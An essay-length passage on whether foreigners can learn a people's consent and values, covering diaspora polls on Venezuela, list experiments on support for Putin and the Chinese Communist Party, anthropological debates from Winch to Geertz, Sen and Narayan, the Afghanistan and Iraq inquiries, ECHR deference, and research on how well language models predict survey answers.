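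Polls of Venezuelans show how badly a diaspora can represent the people at home. Caracol Radio's *Venezolanos en el exterior apoyan una intervención militar de Estados Unidos* (2026) describes a poll by the firm AtlasIntel, taken before American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026. In that poll, 64% of Venezuelans abroad supported American military intervention to remove him, against 34% of those in the country. AtlasIntel polled both groups again on 5–11 January. According to Exame's *Trump na Venezuela* (2026), 90.8% of the diaspora approved of the operation, against 46.7% of residents.

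Michael Shifter of the Inter-American Dialogue, a research centre, said that emigrants are more willing to take risks than people who would face the consequences directly. But Caracol Radio notes that fear of reprisals kept many residents from speaking openly about foreign intervention, so part of the gap between emigrants and residents may reflect residents' caution with pollsters. An official could not correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the diaspora's figure, because the gap was 30 points in the earlier poll and 44 in the later one.

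The choice of sample can also determine whether a poll finds a majority. Exame reports 57.7% approval among Venezuelan residents and emigrants together, with emigrants given about a quarter of the weight. Among residents alone, fewer than half approved. A poll of Cyprus would face the same difficulty, which Parry calls the demos problem. He imagines France considering an intervention to stop renewed sectarian violence in Northern Ireland. If every British citizen had a say, the English could refuse on behalf of people who were being attacked and wanted help. Yet Parry thinks bystanders may deserve a say if an intervention would endanger them or reshape their institutions. By that standard, a family in Caracas has a stronger claim than a family in Miami, although emigrants who hope to return also have some stake.

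Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* proposes deliberative polling to make up for the lack of local authorisation. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample receives balanced information and discusses it before answering. This would help people whose views depend on censored news, but it would do little for people who are afraid, since they would have to talk about politics in front of strangers who might be informers.

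Parry also considers a relaxed standard of consent, under which interveners could act unless a people explicitly and validly refuses, much as a hospital may give blood to an unconscious patient without waiting for her agreement. A dictator could then no longer block a rescue by silencing the victims. But this would put the burden of proof on those who oppose intervention, and outsiders might be freest to act where they knew least about what people wanted. Parry finds the relaxed standard most plausible when the abuses are extreme, the intervention is limited to stopping them, and the population runs little risk. He thinks explicit consent might be necessary for a long occupation that rebuilds a country's institutions.

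Renzo's alternative is for interveners to consider a people's hypothetical consent when it has left no record of its wishes. This respects the people more than acting on a foreigner's idea of its interests does. However, foreigners can predict what a people would say only if they know its values, commitments and political traditions. Walzer thinks they know too little about these things, so hypothetical consent does not solve the problem of their ignorance.

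### Why revolutions surprise insiders too

Surveying a representative sample of the people avoids the problems with emigrants and predictions, but respondents may still misrepresent their views, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2015) points out that even a small chance of punishment may stop someone from telling a pollster that she dislikes the ruler. She may also say what she thinks everyone else says, even if she doesn't particularly fear the police.

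Kuran used preference falsification to explain why regimes that look secure can collapse within weeks. People decide whether to protest partly based on how many others are already protesting. Suppose all ten people in a village privately hate the government. One of them, Ana, will protest whatever the others do. Two neighbours will join once two people are in the square, another once there are three, the next once there are four, and so on up to the most cautious, who needs to see nine. Ana protests alone, because nobody is willing to be the second.

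Now suppose one of the two neighbours loses her job and becomes willing to join a single protester. She joins Ana, the other neighbour then joins the two of them, and soon all ten villagers are in the square. Nobody's opinion of the government had to change much. An observer who knew that all ten hated it would still not have foreseen the revolt unless he also knew how many others had to be protesting before each villager would join. The villagers would be as surprised as he was, since each knew only her own thoughts.

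Kuran's best-known case was the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe, which astonished Communist leaders and many dissidents as well as Western governments. A dictator has spies that a foreign embassy lacks, but they too hear what people think it is safe to say. Frye and colleagues note that autocrats usually lack the free elections and open media that would show them how much support they have. Ordinary citizens hear franker talk from friends and relatives, but those people are few and tend to resemble one another.

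Citizens, too, can be ignorant of whether their people accepts its government. A foreigner with a good survey might know more about it than a citizen who relies on gossip, and a dissident who calls a general strike in the people's name may be wrong about what the people want. Walzer gives a tyrant's subjects the right to rebel without requiring them to measure public opinion first. If he denies the same freedom to an equally well-informed foreigner, the argument from ignorance cannot justify the difference. The justification may instead be that the country belongs to its people, or that insiders will bear the consequences of a mistake.

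### Counting statements without naming them

A list experiment is a survey method that estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any respondent revealing whether they hold it. Suppose researchers divide 1,000 people at random into two groups. They show one group three harmless statements and ask how many each person agrees with, but not which ones. The average answer is 1.5. They show the other group the same statements plus "I support the president", and the average is 2.1. Because the groups were chosen at random, they should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 0.6 must come from the added statement, so about 60% of people support the president.

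Frye and colleagues describe a classic use of the method in the American South. Researchers asked people how many things on a list, such as a higher tax on gasoline, would make them angry. The average was 1.95 for the shorter list and 2.37 for the list that also included a black family moving in next door. The difference implies that 42% of Southern respondents would have been angry about the family, though none had to say so to an interviewer.

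This privacy makes the estimate much less precise. In the example of the president, suppose the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1. The margin of error for the difference between the averages is then

1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500) ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 percentage points. Support could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%, so the researchers could not be confident that the president had a majority. If the same 1,000 people had answered a direct question honestly, the margin would have been about 3 points. To halve the list experiment's margin, the researchers would need 4,000 people.

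The method also doesn't fully protect privacy. Someone who sees all four statements and answers "none" reveals that she does not support the president. If she realises this, she may say "one" to be safe, and the method will then overestimate his support.

### How popular is Putin?

In January and March 2015, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used list experiments to check the approval ratings of the Russian president, Vladimir Putin (*Is Putin's popularity real?*, 2017). The Levada Center, a well-regarded Russian polling firm, questioned about 1,600 people each time. Asked directly, 86% supported Putin in January and 88% in March. In one January experiment, one group said how many of three other current politicians they supported, and the average was 1.11. A second group saw the same list with Putin added and averaged 1.92, which implies that 81% supported him. A list of past leaders, including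 Stalin, gave 79%. The researchers estimated his support at about 80%, within ten points of the direct answers.

Frye and colleagues had already calculated how far fear of answering "none" could have distorted these results. Between 33% and 37% of the January respondents whose list included Putin said they supported exactly one politician on it. If all of them secretly supported none, Putin's support would fall to about 45%. That assumption is very unlikely, because it would mean that no one in the sample supported only Putin among the politicians listed.

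The group repeated the experiments between November 2020 and June 2022, as the Russian state became more openly repressive. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger gaps between the direct answers and the list estimates. The group also ran placebo experiments, which apply the same method to people Russians have no obvious reason to lie about, such as the Cuban leader Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. The results below include some for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom the authorities had recently arrested.

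| Figure and date | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% | 5 to 7 |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Navalny, February 2021 | 20% | 15–21% | −1 to 5 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21 to 23 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% | 21 to 29 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% | 14 to 31 |

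In 2021, the method lowered measured support for Brezhnev, who had been dead for almost forty years, by as much as it lowered support for Putin. Without placebos such as Brezhnev, an outsider might have concluded that most Russians privately opposed Putin. Frye and colleagues attribute much of the drop to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount items as a list gets longer. A prominent name may also make the others on the list look less attractive.

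The placebos allow a rough correction. In June 2022, the experiments that used lists of leaders had a gap of 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro. If deflation was the same for both, fear might explain the remaining 7 points or so. But each gap has a margin of error of roughly 9 points, which makes the margin for the remainder about 12, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to nearly 20. The experiments that used lists of statements had gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, which leaves nothing for fear to explain.

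Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as direct polls suggested, though they cannot be sure. They also acknowledge that deflation may differ between politicians, and if it does, their experiments could not establish how popular any of them was. They are more confident that Putin's support rose after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, because both the direct answers and the list estimates went up.

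A list experiment also cannot measure the views of people who refuse to take part. In June 2022 the cooperation rate was 43%. If 84% of those who took part supported Putin but only half of the rest did, his support in the whole population would be about 65%.

### How many Chinese support the Communist Party?

In June and November 2020, another team of researchers ran online list experiments on support for the Chinese Communist Party, each with about 2,000 people and quotas to match the census for age, gender, income and province. When asked directly in June, 94% said they supported the leadership of Xi Jinping, 91% said the government worked for the people, and 86% said China's system of government was best. The figures were lower in the list experiments, at between 65% and 70% for Xi, about 65% for the government, and just over half for the system. On average, people seemed to overstate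 their support by more than 25 points. The researchers treat even the lower figures as upper bounds, because some respondents may have worried that the state was watching them online.

Other experiments in China found less falsification. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) found that people overstated their trust in the central and local governments by 5 to 14 points. The questions differed, so both results may be right.

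The Russian placebos are a reason for caution about the larger Chinese figure. In Russia, using lists of statements lowered measured support for Castro by 31 points, and the Chinese experiments also used such lists. Without a similar placebo from China, one cannot tell how much of a 25-point gap comes from fear.

Another Chinese result is harder to explain by deflation. Of the people who told the researchers directly that they would not join a protest, only 8% gave fear of the consequences as the reason. In the list experiments, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Deflation would have lowered this second figure. Careless answers could have raised it, because random answering pulls every estimate towards 50%. But about three in four respondents would have had to answer at random to raise it from 8% to nearly 40%. So fear was probably much more common than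 people admitted, even if the exact number is doubtful.

The same experiments show how a direct poll can mislead foreigners about which groups are discontented. Asked directly, ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi. In the list experiments, support for him was about 20 points higher among the Han, so a foreign official who relied on the direct answers would have mistaken the minorities' greater fear for loyalty.

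### Approving of leaders and consenting to foreigners

Even an exact approval rating would not show that a people consents to its regime. A list experiment can reduce respondents' fear by keeping their answers private, but it cannot correct for opinions formed without news that the state has withheld. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that biased media may have shaped Russians' sincere opinions of Putin. A Russian may also approve of him only because the alternatives look worse. Few Russians liked the current politicians on the researchers' lists, who led parties that the Kremlin tolerated. In China, list experiments estimated higher support for Xi than for the system of government, so some people apparently supported him without thinking the system was the best.

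An honest election would be better evidence than a poll in some ways, because a secret ballot protects voters more completely than a list experiment does, and voters know that their votes may have consequences. But a government can bar the strongest candidates or falsify the count, and outsiders can learn voters' real wishes from an unfair election only if they can obtain the true results. Even a fair election shows only whom people prefer to govern them, so Venezuelans who voted against Maduro would not have been asking the United States to capture him.

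People may support one kind of foreign pressure and reject another. In October 2025, while the United States was building up its forces in the Caribbean, the firm DC Consultores questioned 1,103 people across Venezuela. New Lines Magazine's *What Venezuelans Are Thinking Amid US Saber Rattling* reports that 86% supported what Trump was doing at the time, 49% thought he should capture key officials of the regime, and 17% thought he should intervene militarily in Venezuela. An American official could have cited the same poll as proof that Venezuelans overwhelmingly backed Washington or overwhelmingly opposed an invasion.

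The AtlasIntel poll of 5–11 January 2026, taken in the week after Maduro's capture, is more specific because respondents, including 1,539 residents of Venezuela, were asked about an operation that people had seen. The Straits Times' *Venezuelans say Machado should lead country after Maduro’s capture* reports that 47% supported the operation, just over a quarter opposed it, and nearly 28% did not know. The operation falls slightly short of the consent requirement if most people must agree, but meets it easily if it is enough that most people do not refuse. Those who did not know could decide the matter, and some of them may have been afraid to give their opinion, since Maduro's deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, was running the country.

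The poll also came too late to be consent in the ordinary sense. Patients consent before an operation, and their satisfaction afterwards does not show that they would have agreed to it. Many Venezuelans may have feared a long war in October and felt relieved in January that there had not been one.

Venezuelans' approval of Maduro's capture did not extend to what followed. In the January poll, 51.6% of residents wanted the opposition leader María Corina Machado to take over, and only 14% wanted Rodríguez, whom Trump recognised as interim leader. *Poll finds Venezuelans' view of Delcy Rodríguez — and Trump's support of her* (Padgett, 2026) reports an April survey by Meganálisis in which almost 90% of people in Venezuela disapproved of Trump's backing for Rodríguez. At the end of November, The Wall Street Journal's *Venezuelans Sour on Trump’s Post-Maduro Strategy* (2026) described a poll showing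 growing frustration with the government in Caracas, as Venezuelans demanded elections and economic relief.

Washington could have learned more in advance from a more exact poll question. Pollsters could have asked Venezuelans in October whether they wanted American forces to remove Maduro if his deputy would then govern with American support and no date for elections. An intervener that wants consent to its whole plan has to have a plan, tell people what it is, and ask again when it changes.

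## Do insiders understand their community's values and history better?

A foreign government cannot learn from even a good poll how a country's courts and families work, or why people put up with institutions they complain about. If Walzer is right that understanding such things takes direct experience, the members of a community have a lasting advantage over foreigners. This is a stronger claim than Mill's view that people usually judge their own affairs best.

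### What members know without saying it

Insiders may have tacit knowledge of their community, which they show in practice but cannot fully put into words. Almost any native speaker of English will say "a big old red barn" and reject "a red old big barn", but few could state the rule. In the same way, members of a community may know when an invitation is sincere, how large a bribe a policeman expects, and which insult a family will not forgive. If a foreign official drafting a land law for a mountain valley asks an old farmer for the local rules, he will get an incomplete list. But if he shows the farmer a particular boundary, the farmer may see at once that two families will fight over it.

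The official should therefore try out his plans on the people who would live under them. Tacit knowledge is a reason for staying out only if he can't do this, perhaps because the farmers are afraid of him or because he has to act within days. Tacit knowledge is also limited by experience. The farmer may never have seen what a copper mine does to a valley, and a foreigner who has studied mining towns may have a better idea.

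Another reason some practices are hard to understand is that they make sense only within a way of life. According to Lukes's *Synopsis of Winch*, the British philosopher Peter Winch started *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964) from the difficulty of making sense of institutions whose standards of rationality seem to conflict with our own. His main example came from the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, who had lived among the Azande of central Africa. The Azande blamed many misfortunes on witches. To find out who was responsible, they asked a question while giving poison to a chicken, and took its death or survival as the answer.

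Neither Evans-Pritchard nor Winch thought the Azande were stupid. Mounce (1973), in an article with the same title as Winch's, *Understanding a Primitive Society*, illustrates their shared view with the example of rain. A European who says that rain has natural causes has usually not investigated the matter. He says it because people in his society explain rain that way, and someone brought up elsewhere would just as naturally explain it differently.

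Evans-Pritchard remarked more than once that there are obviously no witches. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014) doubts that Winch criticised him simply for disagreeing with the Azande. Winch's deeper complaint was that Evans-Pritchard judged Zande beliefs as if they were a failed scientific theory.

The Azande held that a man inherits witchcraft from his father, and that examining his corpse can reveal it. A clan consists of men descended from one ancestor, so a single positive result would seem to make them all witches, and a single negative result would clear them all. The Azande could follow this argument, but they did not accept its conclusion. Winch thought that a European who insists they must accept it is the one who has misunderstood, because he is using their beliefs in a way that Zande life does not.

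If Winch is right, a colonial official who abolished the oracle because it could not detect witches might also unknowingly abolish a way of settling quarrels. This is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that outsiders cannot understand the Azande. Winch never did fieldwork among them. He relied on a book by Evans-Pritchard, who was also an outsider, and would have had little to argue from if Evans-Pritchard had learned nothing about what the oracle meant. Nor does Winch's argument show that members always judge their own practices correctly. A Zande man whose neighbours accuse him because a chicken died has good reason to ask what its death has to do with his guilt.

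### Understanding without belonging

In *From the Native's Point of View*, the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz (1974) argued that anthropologists can understand a people without becoming like them, or, as he put it, "you don't have to be one to know one." He cited the posthumously published private diary of Bronislaw Malinowski, a pioneer of fieldwork. Anthropologists had credited Malinowski with an almost magical sympathy for the people he studied, but in the diary he is rude about them and often wishes he were elsewhere. Geertz concluded from this that Malinowski's research had not depended on feeling as they did.

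Geertz distinguishes "experience-near" concepts such as "love", which people use without effort to describe what they and their neighbours feel, from the "experience-distant" concepts of specialists, such as the psychoanalyst's "object cathexis". He says people are so used to their experience-near concepts that they hardly notice having any. In one sense nobody knows better than the Balinese what they are doing, but a visitor may be better at explaining it, just as a foreign student with a grammar book may explain the order of English adjectives better than native speakers can.

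Geertz studied the words, titles and customs through which people present themselves to one another. He argues that the Balinese word *lek*, usually translated as "shame", is closer to stage fright, the fear of botching a public performance so that the individual shows through the role. To see this, he had to know that the Balinese treat social life as a kind of theatre with a fixed cast, and he learned this partly from words like *lek*. He compares this movement between the detail and the whole to learning baseball, since nobody can know what a catcher's mitt is without knowing something about the game.

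In Java, the anthropologist Clifford Geertz met a young man whose wife, the centre of his life, had suddenly died. The widower greeted everyone with a set smile and apologised formally for her absence, because he believed one should be "smooth inside and out". A foreign official who met him might conclude that he felt very little. An official who misread a whole town this way could mistake its politeness for consent.

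Geertz shows that an outsider can avoid such mistakes, but not that a foreign government will. He studied his three societies intensively. He says that people have to tolerate an anthropologist's intrusions before the anthropologist can learn much, and they may be less willing to tolerate an official who arrives with an army. He claims only an "accurate, or half-accurate" sense of what people are like, and thinks an anthropologist largely cannot perceive what they perceive. An outsider who understood what *lek* means also wouldn't know from that alone how many Balinese accept their government.

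### What members may not see

Members can also be wrong about their own history. For almost fifty years the Soviet government blamed Germany for killing some 22,000 Polish officers and other prisoners whom Soviet secret police had shot in 1940. Communist Poland's censors kept the truth out of its newspapers, while a historian in London could read and publish the evidence. But many Poles disbelieved the official account, partly because the victims' families knew that the letters had stopped while the Soviets still held the prisoners. Censorship can leave members with less documentary evidence than foreigners have, but members may still learn part of the truth from family and friends.

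Habit can mislead people even without censorship. In *Objectivity and Position* (1992), the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen compared how ill Indians said they were with how long they lived. In the state of Kerala, life expectancy was over 70 years, against an Indian average of 57, yet people there reported by far the most illness in India. People in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh, where death rates were extremely high, reported very little. Americans reported even more illness than Keralans. Sen attributes this pattern to schooling and better clinics, which make people readier to recognise an illness and act on it. An official who ranked the three populations by how healthy people thought they were would have put them in reverse order.

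Sen found a similar gap between men and women. Surveys had found no strong sense among rural Indian women that they were worse off than men, although women did systematically worse on death rates, literacy and diseases related to nutrition. In a study of Bengal in 1944, after the famine, widowers complained a great deal of indifferent health, while widows hardly mentioned it.

Later research supports his doubts about what people report. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared Indians' reports of their own health with their diagnostic test results and found that the reports substantially understated high blood pressure and lung disease. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that richer Indians report more illness than poorer ones, although the poor die younger.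 However, *In general, how do you feel today?* describes the opposing view that self-reports are valuable in themselves, because how healthy people feel largely determines whether they seek treatment. Political beliefs also affect what people do. A people that wrongly thinks its government is honest may still fight for it, so an outsider who knows better would be foolish to ignore that belief.

Sen calls an observation "positionally objective" when other people in the same position would confirm it, as anyone standing on the earth would confirm that the moon looks small. Rural women with the same schooling and customs may likewise agree that their households are fair, so he does not dismiss their view as a personal quirk. But he denies that living in such a society forces anyone to hold it. Other members can reject the belief and criticize it from inside. Sen himself grew up in Bengal and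 saw the inequality without being a foreigner, though he needed the death rates to see it.

Distance can help when everyone in a community shares the same prejudice. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), which develops an argument from his article *Open and Closed Impartiality* (2002), Sen takes an example from Adam Smith. Smith thought that even Plato and Aristotle supported the Athenian practice of infanticide because they were unfamiliar with societies that functioned well without it. An assembly of Athenians could have set aside every private interest and still approved the practice, because nobody present would have questioned it. Sen uses the term closed impartiality for impartial judgment that is confined to a community's own members. Under open impartiality, people also ask how their conduct looks to fair-minded observers from elsewhere.

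The proposal's weakness is that outside observers have prejudices too. A visitor whose own city also abandoned unwanted infants would not have helped the Athenians. They needed evidence that a city could do without the practice, and a well-travelled Athenian might have supplied it.

*The Idea of Justice* gives outsiders a right to be heard, which is much weaker than a right to intervene. Sen says that they come in "not as arbitrators" but as people whose views help members to understand a problem less partially. He distinguishes listening to someone because she belongs to the group that is deciding from listening to her because she has something to teach it. A foreigner may qualify on the second ground alone. In his earlier lecture, Sen said that an arrangement approved by an impartial spectator lacks the ethical force of one that all the people involved have agreed to. He also warns against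 treating disagreement as a failure to understand, since people cannot really disagree about something unless they understand what is in dispute.

### Who speaks for a community?

Whether someone is an insider depends on the question being asked. Geertz knew a Moroccan who lived in the town of Sefrou and worked in the city of Fez. People in Fez called him a Sefroui, after his town. In Sefrou, people from outside his tribe called him a Yazghi, after the tribe. People in the tribe used the name of his branch, people in that branch used the name of a smaller division, and the few people in that division used the name of his lineage. In Egypt he would have been a Maghrebi, a North African. Each name distinguishes him from a different set of people. If a foreign official asked "the Moroccans" about a grazing dispute in the tribe's territory, the people who answered might know little more about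 it than the official did.

People who claim to speak for a culture may also be protecting their own position in it. Before the American invasion of 2001, Afghanistan's Taliban leaders insisted that only Islamic clerics committed to the Sharia should try Osama bin Laden. *The Idea of Justice* points out that such a court might, in principle, have shown him no favour. But every judge would have accepted the same religious code, so an Afghan who rejected it would have had no voice.

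The philosopher Uma Narayan, in *Dislocating Cultures* (1997), describes how people in India dismissed feminists like her as Westernised. She answers that she learned about the treatment of women from her mother's unhappiness at home in India, well before she read Western feminists. She also notes that Hindu nationalists who object to foreign influence readily use television. In her view, calling a criticism Western often serves to silence a member of the community without answering her. An outsider who refuses on principle to listen to critics of "Indian culture" therefore takes a side in an argument among Indians.

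Narayan is equally critical of foreigners who think they understand. In dowry murders, a husband or his relatives kill his wife, often by burning her, after demanding more money from her family. Some Western accounts connected the burning with Hindu ritual. Narayan suggests instead that killers used fire because many kitchens had a kerosene stove, and because a fire destroys evidence and looks like an accident. By her rough calculation, American women were about as likely to be killed by their partners as Indian women were to be killed over dowry, yet Americans seldom blamed the killings in their own country on American culture.

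These foreigners were right that the murders were happening and were immoral. But they misunderstood the cause, which anyone trying to stop the murders needs to know. A campaign against Hindu ritual would do little to stop husbands who kill for money. Together, Narayan's two arguments imply that outsiders should listen to the members whom a practice harms, because the powerful may misrepresent what the community wants and the victims are likely to know how the practice works.

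### What interveners' own reviews found

The United States spent twenty years trying to rebuild Afghanistan. In *What We Need to Learn* (2021), the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, the American watchdog for reconstruction spending, concluded that the government had not understood the Afghan context and so had failed to adapt its work to it. American officials promoted a formal legal system in a country where people settled 80 to 90% of their disputes informally. They trained Afghan soldiers on advanced weapons the soldiers could not maintain. They often gave power to local strongmen who preyed on the population, and some of their projects to reduce conflict made it worse.

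The inspector general says officials often lacked information because it was hard to collect. The government also lost what its staff had learned. People rotated out of the country so often that the review describes agencies as suffering "annual lobotomies". It also describes police advisers who had watched American television shows to learn about policing. Few of these officials had time to learn a district the way Geertz learned Sefrou.

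Britain's Iraq Inquiry, chaired by John Chilcot, reported in 2016 on the 2003 invasion. Its best-known findings concern Iraq's weapons, which were a regime secret rather than part of the community's way of life, but it also examined what ministers knew about the country they were about to help govern. It found that officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion. It therefore disagreed with Tony Blair, the prime minister at the time, who had told the Inquiry that nobody could have known in advance about the difficulties that followed.

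Sorting the two reviews' examples by who had the information gives a mixed picture:

| What the interveners did not know or did not use | Who had the information |
|---|---|
| How well Iraq's civil service would work after its leaders had gone | Probably nobody |
| Which Afghan strongmen preyed on their neighbours | Many local people, but American officials found it hard to collect |
| How Afghans settled most disputes | Anyone who had asked them |
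| How far Iraq's infrastructure had decayed since 1991 | The British government |
| The risk of internal strife in Iraq | The British government |

The Inquiry says only that the abilities of Iraq's civil servants were difficult to assess. It seems likely that Iraqis could not have judged them well either, because the same party had ruled since 1968 and no one had seen the administration work without it. Insiders did have an advantage in the second row, of the kind Walzer has in mind. An American who arrived for a year would have struggled to learn whom a village feared, and the villagers had good reasons not to tell him.

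The last two rows give the argument from ignorance little support. The British government could hardly claim ignorance, and another study of Iraq might have been ignored too. Its failure was closer to the biased judgement that defenders of a firm rule against intervening warn about. This evidence calls for some caution, because governments receive many warnings and it is easy to pick out the ones that came true after a disaster. Still, these warnings were not obscure, and a government planning to run part of a country could be expected to prepare for civil strife there.

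### A court that defers to national authorities

The European Court of Human Rights turned the insider's advantage into a legal rule in *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976). In 1971 the British authorities prosecuted the publisher Richard Handyside over *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish reference book for schoolchildren with a frank section on sex, and an English court convicted him under the obscenity laws. He complained to the European Court that the conviction violated his freedom of expression, and lost by thirteen votes to one.

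The European Court of Human Rights found no uniform European conception of morals. It held that national authorities, through their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries", are in principle better placed than an international judge to say what morals require and whether a restriction is necessary. The Court therefore leaves states some room for judgement, called a margin of appreciation, and checks whether they have stayed within it. The preamble to the European Convention on Human Rights has mentioned the margin since 2021.

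Review by a court whose authority states have accepted by treaty differs from military intervention, but the Court's rule shows how outsiders can defer to insiders by degrees. The judges gave Britain's view extra weight without treating it as final. They also had to decide whose view counted as Britain's. Handyside was British too, and prosecutions of the book in Scotland had failed. The country's "vital forces" evidently disagreed about the book, and the Court deferred to the officials who had brought the case.

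The European Court of Human Rights was less deferential in *Fedotova and Others v Russia* (2023). Three same-sex couples complained that Russian law gave their relationships no legal recognition. The Russian government replied that most Russians disapproved of such relationships. The Court held that states have much less discretion over whether to recognise same-sex couples than over the form of recognition, which need not be marriage. It ruled against Russia by fourteen votes to three because, it said, a minority's rights under the Convention cannot depend on the majority's acceptance.

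The judges could accept the Russian government's account of majority opinion and still rule for the couples, who were also Russian. They did not claim to know Russian opinion better than the government did.

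## How much of the missing knowledge could an AI have?

No foreign ministry could interview every Cuban or read everything written in Cuba, but an AI might be able to. Most research on what AI systems know about whole peoples concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of text. Researchers describe a person or a country to a model, ask it a question from a real survey, and compare its answer with the answers people gave.

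### Predicting whether people accept their institutions

The European Social Survey asks people in 30 countries how much they trust their parliament, police and courts, which is about as close as an ordinary survey comes to asking whether they accept their institutions. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, had two small models answer 42 of the survey's questions in the role of real respondents. When the better model was given only a respondent's age and sex, its country averages typically did not correlate with the real ones. Adding the country's name raised the correlation to 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match. Adding more details, such as income and politics, did not consistently help. The model did best on trust in institutions, with correlations near 0.80.

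The model was less accurate than simply averaging the real figures of neighbouring countries, which gave a typical error of about 6% of the answer scale, against 18% for the model. Within each country, the model's guesses about particular people were almost unrelated to their actual answers. Wang suggests that the model may reproduce what is publicly said about a country rather than what its residents report about themselves. If so, a foreign official who consults it about Cuba will mostly learn about Cuba's reputation.

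Systems built for the purpose can do somewhat better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested one on survey questions withheld from its training. About 4.5% of its predicted answers would have to move to a different option to match the real ones, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model and 5.6% for repeating the national result. The improvement over the national result is about one answer in a hundred, and the questions came from families of surveys the system had already seen.

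Models predict individuals much better when they are given interviews with them. The best-known experiment is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) summarises it, the researchers interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a simulation of each person from the transcript. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as well as the people themselves did two weeks later, so if a woman repeats 80% of her own answers, her simulation gets about 68% of them right. Simulations given only demographic facts managed about 70% on the same relative measure. *Identity from the Outside* cautions that this is a narrow test, because it compares recorded answers and does not measure whether a simulation would convince anyone who knew the person. A simulation would also repeat any lies told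 in the interview, so a Cuban who insincerely praised the president for two hours would get a simulation that praised him too.

An outsider can sometimes know more than members about what the members think. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) used a survey that asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and how many of their compatriots they thought would. On average, people underestimated their compatriots' willingness by about 29 percentage points. The best of four language models came within about 5 points of what people in each country guessed, although ordinary statistical formulas did equally well.

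But the model was predicting the members' mistake, and in the most accurate tests the researchers had given it the survey's figure for how many people were really willing. When the model was given only a country's name, its error was about 7.6 points. Powdthavee and Geiger also cannot rule out that the models' training data included the survey's results, and their national figures may hide differences between regions.

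### Predicting what people value

Models are less reliable about values. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on 16 World Values Survey questions about topics such as religion, immigration and what is morally justifiable, in 63 countries. They compared each model with a simple table giving the most common answer among people of the same country, age, sex, education and type of settlement. The table predicted about 39% of individual answers exactly, while the models predicted between 17% and 28%. The models did much better when asked to predict the distribution of a whole group's answers.

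The models also exaggerated how much people's group determines their views. In an American survey that Chen and colleagues also used, people's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On the international questions, up to 41% of the comparisons showed a large difference in the models' answers between groups that hardly differed in reality. A foreign official who used such a model to draft a constitution might divide power between regions or religions to settle a quarrel that the inhabitants do not have. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to models that receive a demographic description, so models with richer information about each person might do better.

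Models make a different kind of error when they predict how satisfied people are with their lives. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of four older models with the answers of 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models' average error was between 1.57 and 1.80 points, against 1.37 for ordinary regression. After adjustment for income, health and similar facts, people's answers put countries between 2.1 points below the United States and 1 point above it, but the models placed most countries within half a point of it. The models also gave too little weight to how free people felt and too much to how important they thought democracy was, and a government considering whether to overthrow a dictator would want to weigh both correctly.

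To see why the models went wrong, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave them made-up research linking life satisfaction to factors such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. Three of the four models then extended the supposed effects to factors that merely sounded similar. A model that generalizes this way may err when a familiar English word is used to translate a term that has a different place in another people's life, as "shame" is for the Balinese *lek*. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) also finds that models understate how much well-being varies, though they largely preserve its relation to people's social and economic position.

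Language also matters. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) cites 2024 research in which GPT-4o, then a leading model, made five times as many errors about a society's values when there was little digital text in that society's language. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, but tests do not always cover the places where it was widest. For example, *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) puts 101 values questions to GPT-5.4 and three other models in seven languages, but the languages are widely spoken and the countries are ones where many people had answered the World Values Survey.

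### Asking people directly

An AI that can talk to people can ask them what they think. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages took part within a week. The interviewer asked everyone the same questions about AI, then adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. In response to the follow-up questions, people who had first said they wanted to automate their e-mail often said they wanted more time with their families, which a questionnaire with fixed answers could have missed.

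The interviewees were active users who had volunteered, and almost half lived in North America or Western Europe, so they don't represent humanity as a whole. About 2,000 lived in sub-Saharan Africa and fewer than 1,000 in Central Asia. Anthropic also acknowledges that asking about hopes before fears may have encouraged people to dwell on the positive. Claude both conducted the interviews and classified the answers, so any misunderstanding it has of a culture could affect both.

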